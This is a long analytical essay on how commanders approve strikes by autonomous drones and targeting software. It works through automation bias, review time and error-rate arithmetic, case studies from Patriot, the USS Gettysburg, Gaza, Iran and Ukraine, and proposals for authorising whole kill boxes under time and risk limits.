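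Soldiers may be warier of a machine's moral advice than of its target labels. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and nobody described following the robot blindly. But an approver may take a label such as "rocket launcher" as a fact rather than as advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

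### When following the machine helps

If software is more accurate than a hurried person, following it more often should improve the results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier study in which this happened. People tended to ignore a highly reliable aid when they had plenty of time, and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they followed it and did as well as the aid or better. The later paper found only a limited benefit.

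Advice has also improved decisions about hostile intent. In Patton, Wickens and colleagues' *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to identify which of six simulated ships was behaving in a hostile way. An imperfect aid highlighted the most likely one, and participants who followed it were faster and more accurate.

Whether people see advice before or after making their own judgement can matter too. In the alien experiment, some of the hurried participants received advice at the start of some puzzles, later in others and not at all in the rest. Among those who tended to rely on the AI too much, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first took longer. In luggage screening with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, time pressure harmed the performance of people who saw the aid's advice before inspecting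 the image themselves, but not of those who saw it afterwards.

These results are a serious objection to the idea that a hurried approver should distrust the software. If an approver has two seconds to decide about a tank on an empty road, accepting the label may well be the best choice. But the aids in these experiments covered the whole decision, whereas software that recognises launchers covers only part of what an approver must decide. An approver who matches the software's performance by always agreeing with it also adds nothing to the decision. That would be a reason to drop the approval altogether rather than a reason to keep a two-second one.

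### What a missed error costs

At the rate assumed earlier, 12 boxes would produce 360 requests an hour. Suppose 2% of these, or 7.2 an hour, are wrong, meaning that a careful reviewer with enough time would refuse them. The table compares three reviewers who approve every correct request and differ only in how many wrong ones they catch.

| Share of wrong requests caught | Wrong strikes per hour | Wrong strikes in four hours | Approval rate |
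|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 6 | 98.4% |
| 40% | 4.3 | 17 | 99.2% |
| None | 7.2 | 29 | 100% |

If the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of wrong strikes triples, because the share of errors that gets through rises from 20% to 60%. Under the earlier invented assumption that every five seconds of review catches half of the remaining errors, catching 80% takes about 12 seconds per request and catching 40% takes about four. A single approver with 360 requests an hour has at most ten seconds for each, which is too little time to catch 80%.

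Even very good software, right 98% of the time, would produce a wrong request about every eight minutes. At 90%, it would produce 36 wrong requests an hour. A reviewer who caught 80% of those would let through about seven an hour, as many as the person in the table who checks nothing.

### Approval rates and planted requests

A 99% approval rate alone gives a commander little evidence that an approver is rubber-stamping requests. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of these requests, because 98% of them are correct. In the table, the approval rates of the careful and the careless reviewer differ by less than one percentage point.

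A low approval rate doesn't prove that a commander is reviewing requests carefully. A commander who refused one request in ten at random would approve 90% and look quite strict, but would catch only a tenth of the wrong requests while turning down about 35 good ones every hour.

The approval rate is more useful when the commander knows how often the software is wrong. A reviewer who refuses 1.6% of requests has caught at most 80% of the wrong ones if 2% of all requests were wrong, and at most 16% if 10% were. But nobody knows the true error rate during a battle, and a strike may destroy the evidence that would show whether a request was wrong.

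A headquarters can avoid this difficulty by planting requests that it knows to be wrong in the approver's queue and counting how many the approver refuses. To test different parts of the review, one request might show a lorry loaded with pipes, another a real launcher with people beside it, and a third a target in a no-fire area that headquarters added ten minutes ago. Some planted requests should be correct, because otherwise a person who refused everything would get a perfect score. Conklin and colleagues propose a related method for their submarine crews, in which the system would occasionally force a human to review an item that it could have handled itself. They also suggest measuring how many real problems people catch relative to their available capacity.

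Twenty planted errors are enough to reveal a large difference between reviewers. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would refuse 16 of them on average, and one who catches 40% would refuse eight. If the headquarters set the pass mark at 13, it would misjudge either reviewer only about 2% or 3% of the time. Telling 80% from 70% would take several hundred planted errors. Comparing the same reviewer's results with two, four and 12 boxes would be most informative, because it would show how many more errors the reviewer misses with each added box. None of the experiments described here measured that.

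If test requests are planted, the software must make it impossible for approving one to launch a weapon. Approvers may learn to spot the fakes, or become more watchful because they know about them, and would then score better than they do in normal work. Someone might also approve a doubtful real request, thinking it is a test. Planting requests is therefore safer in exercises than in real operations, but an exercise without an enemy, real casualties or a fourth hour on shift would probably overstate how well approvers perform. During an operation, each planted request also takes time from real ones, which an approver already at the limit cannot spare.

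## Approvals made in seconds in real operations

There appears to be no public record of one commander approving strikes by autonomous weapons in several kill boxes at once. It may still have happened, since militaries seldom publish how they approve strikes.

The closest public cases each match part of the problem. Crews of the Patriot, a US air defence system, have had about a minute to judge a target that software had identified, but each battery guards one place rather than several kill boxes. Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name on a software-generated list in Gaza, though the weapons weren't autonomous and the officers faced no countdown. The 2026 war in Iran and the war in Ukraine show how many targets a force can now process, but much less is public about how long anyone looks at each one. The evidence is best for air defence, because official inquiries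 examined the mistakes in detail.

### The British Tornado in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The main public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

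The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's display showed it coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The battery's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a signal to an aircraft and gets an automatic reply if the aircraft is friendly. The battery sent the encrypted signal and got no reply because the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry counted the missing code as a contributory factor, although a Tornado without power to its IFF might not have answered that signal either.

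The crew could also have asked their battalion headquarters, which had a wider view of the sky, but only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought this wider view would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The crew followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry mostly criticised earlier decisions by other people. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training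 had not focused on false alarms.

Haste did play a part, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, since it would have been heading for their own radar. An approver in a command post can usually take a second look without risking their own life, although the target, such as a launcher under some trees, may threaten a battalion several kilometres away.

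One minute is also three times the review time assumed in the queue example, and the inquiry's summary doesn't mention any other target competing for the crew's attention. More time per request helps little if the approver has nobody to ask and no second sensor to consult.

### One order to several batteries

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, explains in *Patriot Wars* how they did this. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which a Patriot fires unless a human stops it, but the crews kept their launchers on standby, so no missile could leave until somebody switched a launcher to ready.

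In April 2003, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's seeker to find, and it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

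The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) differs slightly from the official investigation. It reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, several people at different sites agreed and were wrong, much like the soldiers whose reports misled Ramos in Afghanistan.

This is probably the closest air defence case to a commander with several kill boxes, because one person's order affected weapons at more than one site. The tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A commander with several kill boxes could make the same mistake. If two boxes required approval for each strike and two allowed drones to attack unless someone stopped them, a commander who confused them could let a strike go ahead by leaving a request unanswered.

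Patriot soldiers seem to worry about this kind of error more than about excessive trust in the machine. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first on average, and automation bias came seventh. Warrant officers, the technical specialists, were more concerned about automation bias than the others were. The groups were too small for a firm comparison, but people may have to know a system well before they see how it can mislead them.

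An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews had done what their training and their commanders had taught them. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Sending every decision to one higher authority prevented further mistakes of this kind. Luckily, no more missiles came, but the policy could have left the troops on the ground undefended.

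### Intercepting missiles and shells

Patriot did well at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

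Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that such an intercept is too complex and too quick for people to take direct part in. The same applies to the guns that US bases have used to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, General Murray cites these guns as a case where the military already lets automation fire on targets that meet preset criteria. He asks whether a person could make 100 separate engagement decisions against a swarm of incoming drones, and whether anyone needs to when the targets are unmanned. For attacks on people, he insists that a human take part in the decision.

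Defenders have only seconds in these cases because the incoming weapon will land if they don't act. They also have much less to decide. A mortar shell heading for a base has nobody inside it and no civilian use, and its path shows roughly where it will land. Falling debris can still hurt someone, but the defender doesn't have to find out who lives near the target, as the commander looking at the launcher under the trees must do for the farmhouse. That commander often has more than a few seconds to do it.

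The main danger in air defence is that software will mistake something else for an incoming weapon, and the chance of this depends heavily on what else is in the sky. According to the Defense Science Board, the nine missiles arrived amid about 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 batteries watching, there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in all, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

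The same problem can arise with ground targets in kill boxes. Suppose the drones detect 500 farm vehicles for every rocket launcher, and their software identifies every launcher but mistakes one farm vehicle in 500 for a launcher. The software then classifies about 99.8% of vehicles correctly, but about half of its approval requests are for farm vehicles. A commander who knew only the 99.8% figure would probably approve strikes far too quickly.

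### Two friendly jets in about a minute

In a more recent case, the commander made two wrong decisions in quick succession. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the US cruiser Gettysburg was helping to defend an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones from Yemen. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship fired one missile at each of two friendly F/A-18s within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile narrowly missed the second jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

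Many of the captain's sources of information were unreliable that night. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed for about three hours during the evening. The ship's IFF system had been faulty for weeks, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land. People on board believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier, so the crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles.

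The investigators found that the captain had low situation awareness and that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. They did not accept the pressure or the faulty equipment as a sufficient excuse. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised others for failing to speak up and for relying too much on the ship's technology.

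One false belief made both shots seem reasonable. An approver with several kill boxes could similarly make a run of related mistakes. If a patrol had entered the northern box and the display still showed it as clear, every approval there would be at risk until somebody noticed. The earlier estimates of missed errors treated each review as independent, but a commander might make no mistakes for three hours and then several within two minutes.

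Stopping also took longer than firing. After a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch took almost five minutes to give any order to hold or cease fire. Supervised autonomy depends on someone stepping in much faster than that.

### Twenty seconds for a name in Gaza

The best-known report of approvals in seconds concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, using testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers. In an account shared with The Guardian for *The Machine Did It Coldly*, one officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human". According to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), those 20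 seconds were only for making sure the target was male.

According to these sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. The officers also claimed that Israeli intelligence knew the software was right only 90% of the time. If that figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A check that the target was male would have removed only the women and girls among them. Fortune (2024) reported these claims but could not verify them.

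The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this description. In its reply to The Guardian, it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of confirmed militants whom forces may attack. It also denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It says its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each strike.

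The war crimes researcher Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, points out that the military's reply doesn't explicitly deny the 20-second figure. Elliott suggests that the military may be describing how the process should work, while the officers describe how people used it in the first weeks of the war. This is plausible, but the figure seems to come from one unnamed person describing their own work. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

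If the officer's account is right, 60 reviews of 20 seconds each took only 20 minutes of the day. The officer may have had many other duties, but these reviews alone were far below the limit in the queue model. The strikes also didn't have to happen within a minute or two. In the terms of Amoroso and colleagues, the shortage of time was induced. The officers said they spent only seconds on each target because the list was so long and most of the people on it had so little military importance.

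More careful reviews would have been possible with more people. At 20 seconds each, one person working eight hours a day could review 37,000 names in 26 days. At ten minutes each, 20 people working the same hours would need about 39 days. Ten minutes may still be too short to establish that somebody is a militant, but it would let a reviewer look at some of the underlying intelligence.

The pace of bombing is better documented, because the Israeli Air Force published figures. Elliott cites 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at once. Elliott doubts that so few could review targets diligently at that rate. If they divided the targets among themselves, however, they would have had nearly 17 minutes for each. That is much longer than a few seconds, though it could easily be too short for a block of flats.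 Some of the targets were probably known sites that the military had examined before the war.

In a comment on Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objects that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, especially in a large war, and that well-trained staff can make many legal judgements themselves. Cox also warns against relying on unnamed sources. Elliott replies that some decisions have to be quick, but many targets in that first week probably weren't urgent.

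### Iran and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Attacks hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

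Within days, US investigators thought that US forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command that ran the campaign, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the main report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not released it.

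The public therefore knows about the cause mostly from unnamed officials who took part in the investigation. They told the Los Angeles Times that no single decision led to the strike. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the intelligence about the site was out of date. The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. The military had also cut staff from the units that work to protect civilians, and those units never reviewed the site. The officials also blamed overreliance on AI.

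UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

No public finding has yet established how long anyone spent on the school as a target, who gave the final approval, or what the AI tools contributed. The timing of the two hits is also uncertain. A photo caption published by Fox News puts them about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert told Reuters that the images suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes. If the caption is right, there may have been time to call off the second missile.

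The school in Minab was a fixed site, so the deadline for the strike came from the campaign plan. An approver who had spent ten minutes looking at the same outdated file would probably still have approved the strike, so it would be wrong to attribute the error to a hasty approval. A recent satellite image, or a question to someone who knew the town, would have been more useful than extra time with the file. The same problem could arise in a kill box if the map still marked a barn as empty after a family had moved in. A drone's camera could correct that, provided the approver had time to ask the operator to point it at the barn.

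The total of 1,000 targets also doesn't reliably show how fast people approved them. Before the war, Israel had compiled a bank of thousands of Iranian targets and matched each with suitable munitions, according to Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation than any US commander*, which relays reporting by The Economist. Staff could have reviewed many of those targets weeks before the first strike.

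The pace continued after the first day. Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece that calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons, that the US and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy group behind the ARI article on decision times, says it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the software's recommendations properly. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

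### Ukraine's target finder and interceptors

Ukraine has the weapons that most resemble those in the kill box example. Its Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras for enemy equipment, and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Avengers doesn't fire weapons, and people still validate the targets and decide which are worth the limited ammunition.

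The article raises the question of when exhausted analysts and commanders will start to rubber-stamp recommendations that they can't properly re-examine. It doesn't measure how long Ukrainian reviewers take or how many errors they catch. Operators' own accounts of the tempo are also scarce. Carey reports that operators face more engagements than they can meaningfully review, which is consistent with the worry about rubber-stamping, but this report is second-hand.

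Troop shortages and losses in Ukraine would make it likely that approvers are overloaded. Front-line units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and some have as few as 30%. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. When an approver is lost, the remaining approvers take on that person's requests, and a replacement may not know the area.

The Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts Russian drones, doesn't need approval for each interception. The Cipher Brief defends this by arguing that in a mass attack, waiting for a human to approve every shot could lead to more deaths, including those of civilians. Essentially the same argument is made for automatic guns that shoot down mortar shells, and it's fairly strong as long as the Octopus can tell an attack drone from a crewed aircraft. It does little to justify letting drones attack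 ground vehicles without approval. Ukraine mostly hasn't done this. Fully autonomous weapons are still rare there, and most systems use autonomy to steer through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the last part of an attack.

### From totals to seconds per target

Dividing the time by the number of targets in these wars gives short intervals for a whole force, not for any one person, yet commentators often cite the large totals as evidence that people have only seconds to decide. The last column below is calculated as if ten people shared the work around the clock. The real numbers of reviewers aren't public and are probably higher in some cases.

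| Reported volume | What it counts | Average interval for the whole force | Time per target with ten reviewers always on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: up to 12,000 a week | Enemy assets identified by software | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Iran: 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Gaza: 36 an hour in the first 100 hours | Targets struck | 100 seconds | 17 minutes |

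The rows don't count the same thing. Reviewers may reject many of the assets that software identifies, and others may never be proposed for a strike. The Iran and Gaza figures leave out targets that were examined and rejected, so reviewers there had more work than the strike totals show. A target may also need review by several people in turn. The averages also don't show how much the workload rose in busy hours.

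In the four-box example, each box sends one request every two minutes, so the commander would receive 120 an hour from only sixteen drones. By comparison, the whole campaign against Iran hit about 42 targets an hour on its first day, and Avengers identifies at most about 71 assets an hour, averaged over a week. The assumed rate therefore fits an hour of heavy fighting, or software that sends many false requests, better than an ordinary morning.

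If each of the four boxes sent a request only every eight minutes, the approver would receive one every two minutes on average. That load would be no greater than the load from a single box in the queue table, apart from bursts of requests and the added work of switching between boxes.

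## Approving the kill box instead of each strike

A commander can avoid the queue of approval requests by using box authorisation, which lets the drones attack specified kinds of target without separate approval for each strike. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicted that once battles became too fast and complex for people to follow, they would choose only when and where a weapon could act. Michael Carey's August article for the Lieber Institute develops this idea into a procedure much like opening a kill box.

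### Carey's scheme

The first step is to certify each drone by rating how reliably it can carry out a "program", Carey's word for the kinds of target it may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. A drone might have a high rating for attacking tanks by itself and a low one for attacking lorries. Carey doesn't propose a scale or say who would award the ratings.

The commander then divides the battlefield into cells and classifies each one by risk. A cell could be a whole kill box or part of one. A cell is low-risk if it contains no civilians or friendly troops, and a hospital makes it riskier.

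A cell's risk classification limits how autonomously drones may act there. In a low-risk cell, a drone with a suitable rating may attack a specified class of target on its own. In the cell with the hospital, only drones with a higher rating may do so, and the rest need direct human control.

Each designation also has a start and end time. Staff load the boundaries and times before launch, so the drone can follow them without a radio link. It changes program when it crosses a boundary or when its clock reaches a set time. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it flies. Carey would not certify a drone to act alone in a cell where an error that large is unacceptable.

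When the window ends, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. Carey doesn't say what that mode is, but it could mean asking for approval or, without a link, holding fire. As Deveraux reads Directive 3000.09, a US weapon that needs new instructions and can't reach an operator must return to base or destroy itself.

In the four-box example, suppose the western box covers a plain whose inhabitants have left. From 06:00 to 08:00, the commander could let drones attack tanks there without requesting approval for each strike, while drones in the northern box, which contains a farmhouse, would still have to request it. If something went wrong in the west, investigators could look up who classified the box, when, and on what evidence, which is easier than establishing what an approver was thinking during four seconds at 07:32.

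### Trained staff, Aegis settings and advance directives

Deveraux's framework, published in January, has four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. For certification, the Army would train and test the staff who plan and operate autonomous weapons, much as it does the soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. Under authority, proper planning by certified staff would count as the human judgement that US policy requires. Restrictions could include a ban on attacking people or on attacking wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Planners would also have to follow a checklist and set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may go without human contact. For accountability, Deveraux suggests investigations and a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety.

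Deveraux and Carey therefore cover different weaknesses, and a force would probably need both kinds of certification. A well-tested drone can still do harm if the planner describes its targets badly. In one of Deveraux's examples, drones over an enemy supply route may attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three aid lorries, or three families leaving in their cars, would fit that description.

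On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system, captains already select among "doctrines", preset rules for how the system reacts to expected threats, instead of approving every interception. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for ships' combat-system manuals, covers doctrine that crews enter by hand to select and adjust automatic reactions. According to a Navy training slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, captains should use their battle orders to set engagement criteria, planned responses and how much freedom the officer on watch has to release weapons.

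Aegis is a good precedent for making the decision early, but a ship mostly defends itself, and its crew can quickly take back control. Carey accepts that such settings don't transfer easily to attack drones. In a single flight, a drone may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and one setting can't suit all three, so Carey ties the settings to areas on the map.

Aegis crews can still face hard decisions under pressure. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) attributes the shootdown to the mental overload of commanders dealing with several threats at once. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thinks better automation might have prevented it.

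A third model is the "advance control directive", which Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command*. It is based on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators, slowing the fast ones down enough to think about each choice. The resulting directive would state the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what.

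Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the analogy. Much evidence shows that the medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition can change quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions and won't depart from the agreement. This helps with the drone's behaviour, but the surroundings in a kill box can change too.

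### Testing the argument

Carey's argument has three premises: approving each strike fails when commanders have too many to approve, responsibility requires that someone actually make a decision, and classifying an area is such a decision.

The premise about load is well supported, but only above a certain level. With 12 boxes, an approver has at most ten seconds per request, but with one box the approver is busy only 17% of the time. Carey goes further and says the war in Ukraine has made the requirement for a human to approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead", which seems too strong. A Ukrainian drone analyst told Business Insider that the systems now on the battlefield still largely have a human in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Carey also accepts that per-strike approval can still work in less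 hostile conditions and with drones on fibre-optic cables, which the enemy can't jam.

Jamming gives Carey a better argument than overload does for approving the box instead of each strike. A force can reduce overload by opening fewer boxes or adding approvers, but neither helps a drone that has lost its link and can't send a request. Jamming also prevents the commander from withdrawing an authorisation early, though Carey's time limits still work without a link.

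The premise about responsibility is hard to reject. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out that "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality for what the human does, and shares Deveraux's complaint that the phrase neglects earlier human decisions. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information can't be morally responsible for the result. A commander who approves a strike in four seconds decides poorly and with too little information, but so does one who classifies a box hastily. Carey warns that a hurried approver's signature only makes the machine's judgement look like a human one, and a signature on a map could do the same. DiNapoli also wants human control at several stages, so even a careful decision about the area may not be enough on its own.

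The most doubtful premise is that classifying an area can substitute for judging the strikes in it. Carey argues that distinction and proportionality depend largely on where civilians are and what a strike in that place would risk. This is persuasive for an empty plain, because one decision can replace many if they would all have had the same answer. Deveraux quotes a 2018 US working paper that describes a similar case, in which an autonomous weapon is confined to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a military objective, so using the weapon there is much like firing artillery at it.

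A kill box that covers several villages is different because the right answer can change from one target to the next. Classifying the northern box at 06:00 could not have settled whether a family would be in the farmhouse at 07:30. Work's principles raise a similar problem because they require anyone who authorises a weapon to know enough about the intended target and the presence of civilians, but also let the weapon complete the attack without further oversight. A commander who allows this can meet the requirement only by knowing fairly well what the weapon will find.

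The July strike on Zaporizhzhia, in which a Russian drone chose its own target, shows the danger of choosing the wrong area. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the drone had no radio link to its operators, and it missed and exploded against an apartment building where people were sheltering. Somebody had decided to send it towards a petrol station in the city, and an investigator could in principle trace that decision, but this did not protect the people in the building.

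### How an authorisation goes out of date

Suppose scouts find the western box empty at 06:00, and the commander authorises attacks on tanks there for two hours. A car travelling at 40 km/h can cross the 9-kilometre-wide box in about 14 minutes. A car that was just outside the box when the scouts looked could therefore have driven through it by 06:14, with 106 minutes of the authorisation left.

How much this matters depends on traffic. If civilian vehicles enter at random, the chance that at least one has entered since the scouts looked is

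P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where t is the time since they looked and m is the average time between vehicles. The table compares a quiet country road with an area that people have almost completely left. Both traffic levels are assumptions.

| Time since the area was checked | One vehicle every 30 minutes | One vehicle every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 39% | 2% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 10% |
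| 2 hours | 98% | 18% |

On the quiet road, the picture used to approve the kill box will almost certainly be out of date before a two-hour authorisation expires. A single image of an empty road is also weak evidence that nobody uses it. If a vehicle enters every half hour on average and takes 14 minutes to cross, scouts who looked at a random moment would find the road empty more than 60% of the time.

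The drones are looking for tanks, but the software may mistake a car that enters the box for a target, or a drone may hit a tank just as the car passes. People can also appear without crossing the boundary, for example when a family comes out of a cellar. The commander judged at 06:00 that a strike on a tank would endanger no civilians, and by 07:30 nobody has checked whether that is still true.

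The problem is much smaller when the whole mission is short. In January a Swedish drone found several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People had set the limits and started the system. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. A car at 40 km/h covers about 3.6 kilometres in 320 seconds, so it could still reach a target from well outside the immediate area.

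### Surrender, wounds and the choice not to fire

A soldier's status can change faster than the traffic. Forces may not attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a tank crew can gain this protection within seconds. A commander who signed the authorisation an hour earlier can't have taken account of that change, so either the drone has to recognise it or a person has to be watching.

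Deveraux discusses two philosophers who doubt that machines can do this. Leonard Kahn argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and expects machines to struggle to tell whether an enemy is retreating, surrendering or wounded. Robert Sparrow argues that telling soldiers from civilians isn't the same as telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, but he accepts that autonomous weapons could be ethical in roles where surrender seldom comes up. Deveraux expects the technology to improve and notes that commanders don't have to let the weapons attack soldiers on foot. Attacking only vehicles would avoid many of these cases, but a disabled tank could still have a wounded crew inside.

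Even a drone that applied the law perfectly might kill people whom a human would have spared. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, value the human freedom to spare a lawful target and fear that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows. Someone approving each strike might let a retreating lorry full of exhausted soldiers go, although attacking it would be lawful. Under box authorisation, the commander can show such restraint only by excluding whole categories beforehand, such as lorries or retreating units. An approver with three seconds per request probably doesn't show much restraint either, so the objection is strongest where box authorisation would replace approvals that people still have time to consider.

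### Ways to limit the risk

Shortening the window is the most direct way to limit how out of date the commander's information about the box becomes. On the quiet road, cutting the window from two hours to 15 minutes lowers the chance that a civilian vehicle enters the box from 98% to a still substantial 39%.

Narrower target classes reduce the risk of mistaken identity. A commander could authorise attacks only on tracked armoured vehicles, which few civilian vehicles resemble. Deveraux warns that limiting the list to such easily recognised targets would make the weapons less useful. It would also exclude many rocket launchers, because armies often mount them on lorries. Even when a weapon identifies a tank correctly, there may be civilians beside it.

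Automatic closure would stop attacks when something changes. Sensors around the box could detect approaching vehicles and close it before they arrive. To give two minutes' warning of a car at 40 km/h, the sensors would have to cover a belt about 1.3 kilometres wide. Around a box of 9 by 8 kilometres, that belt would add roughly 50 square kilometres, or over 70%, to the area under observation. The closing signal must then reach every drone, including any that the enemy is jamming.

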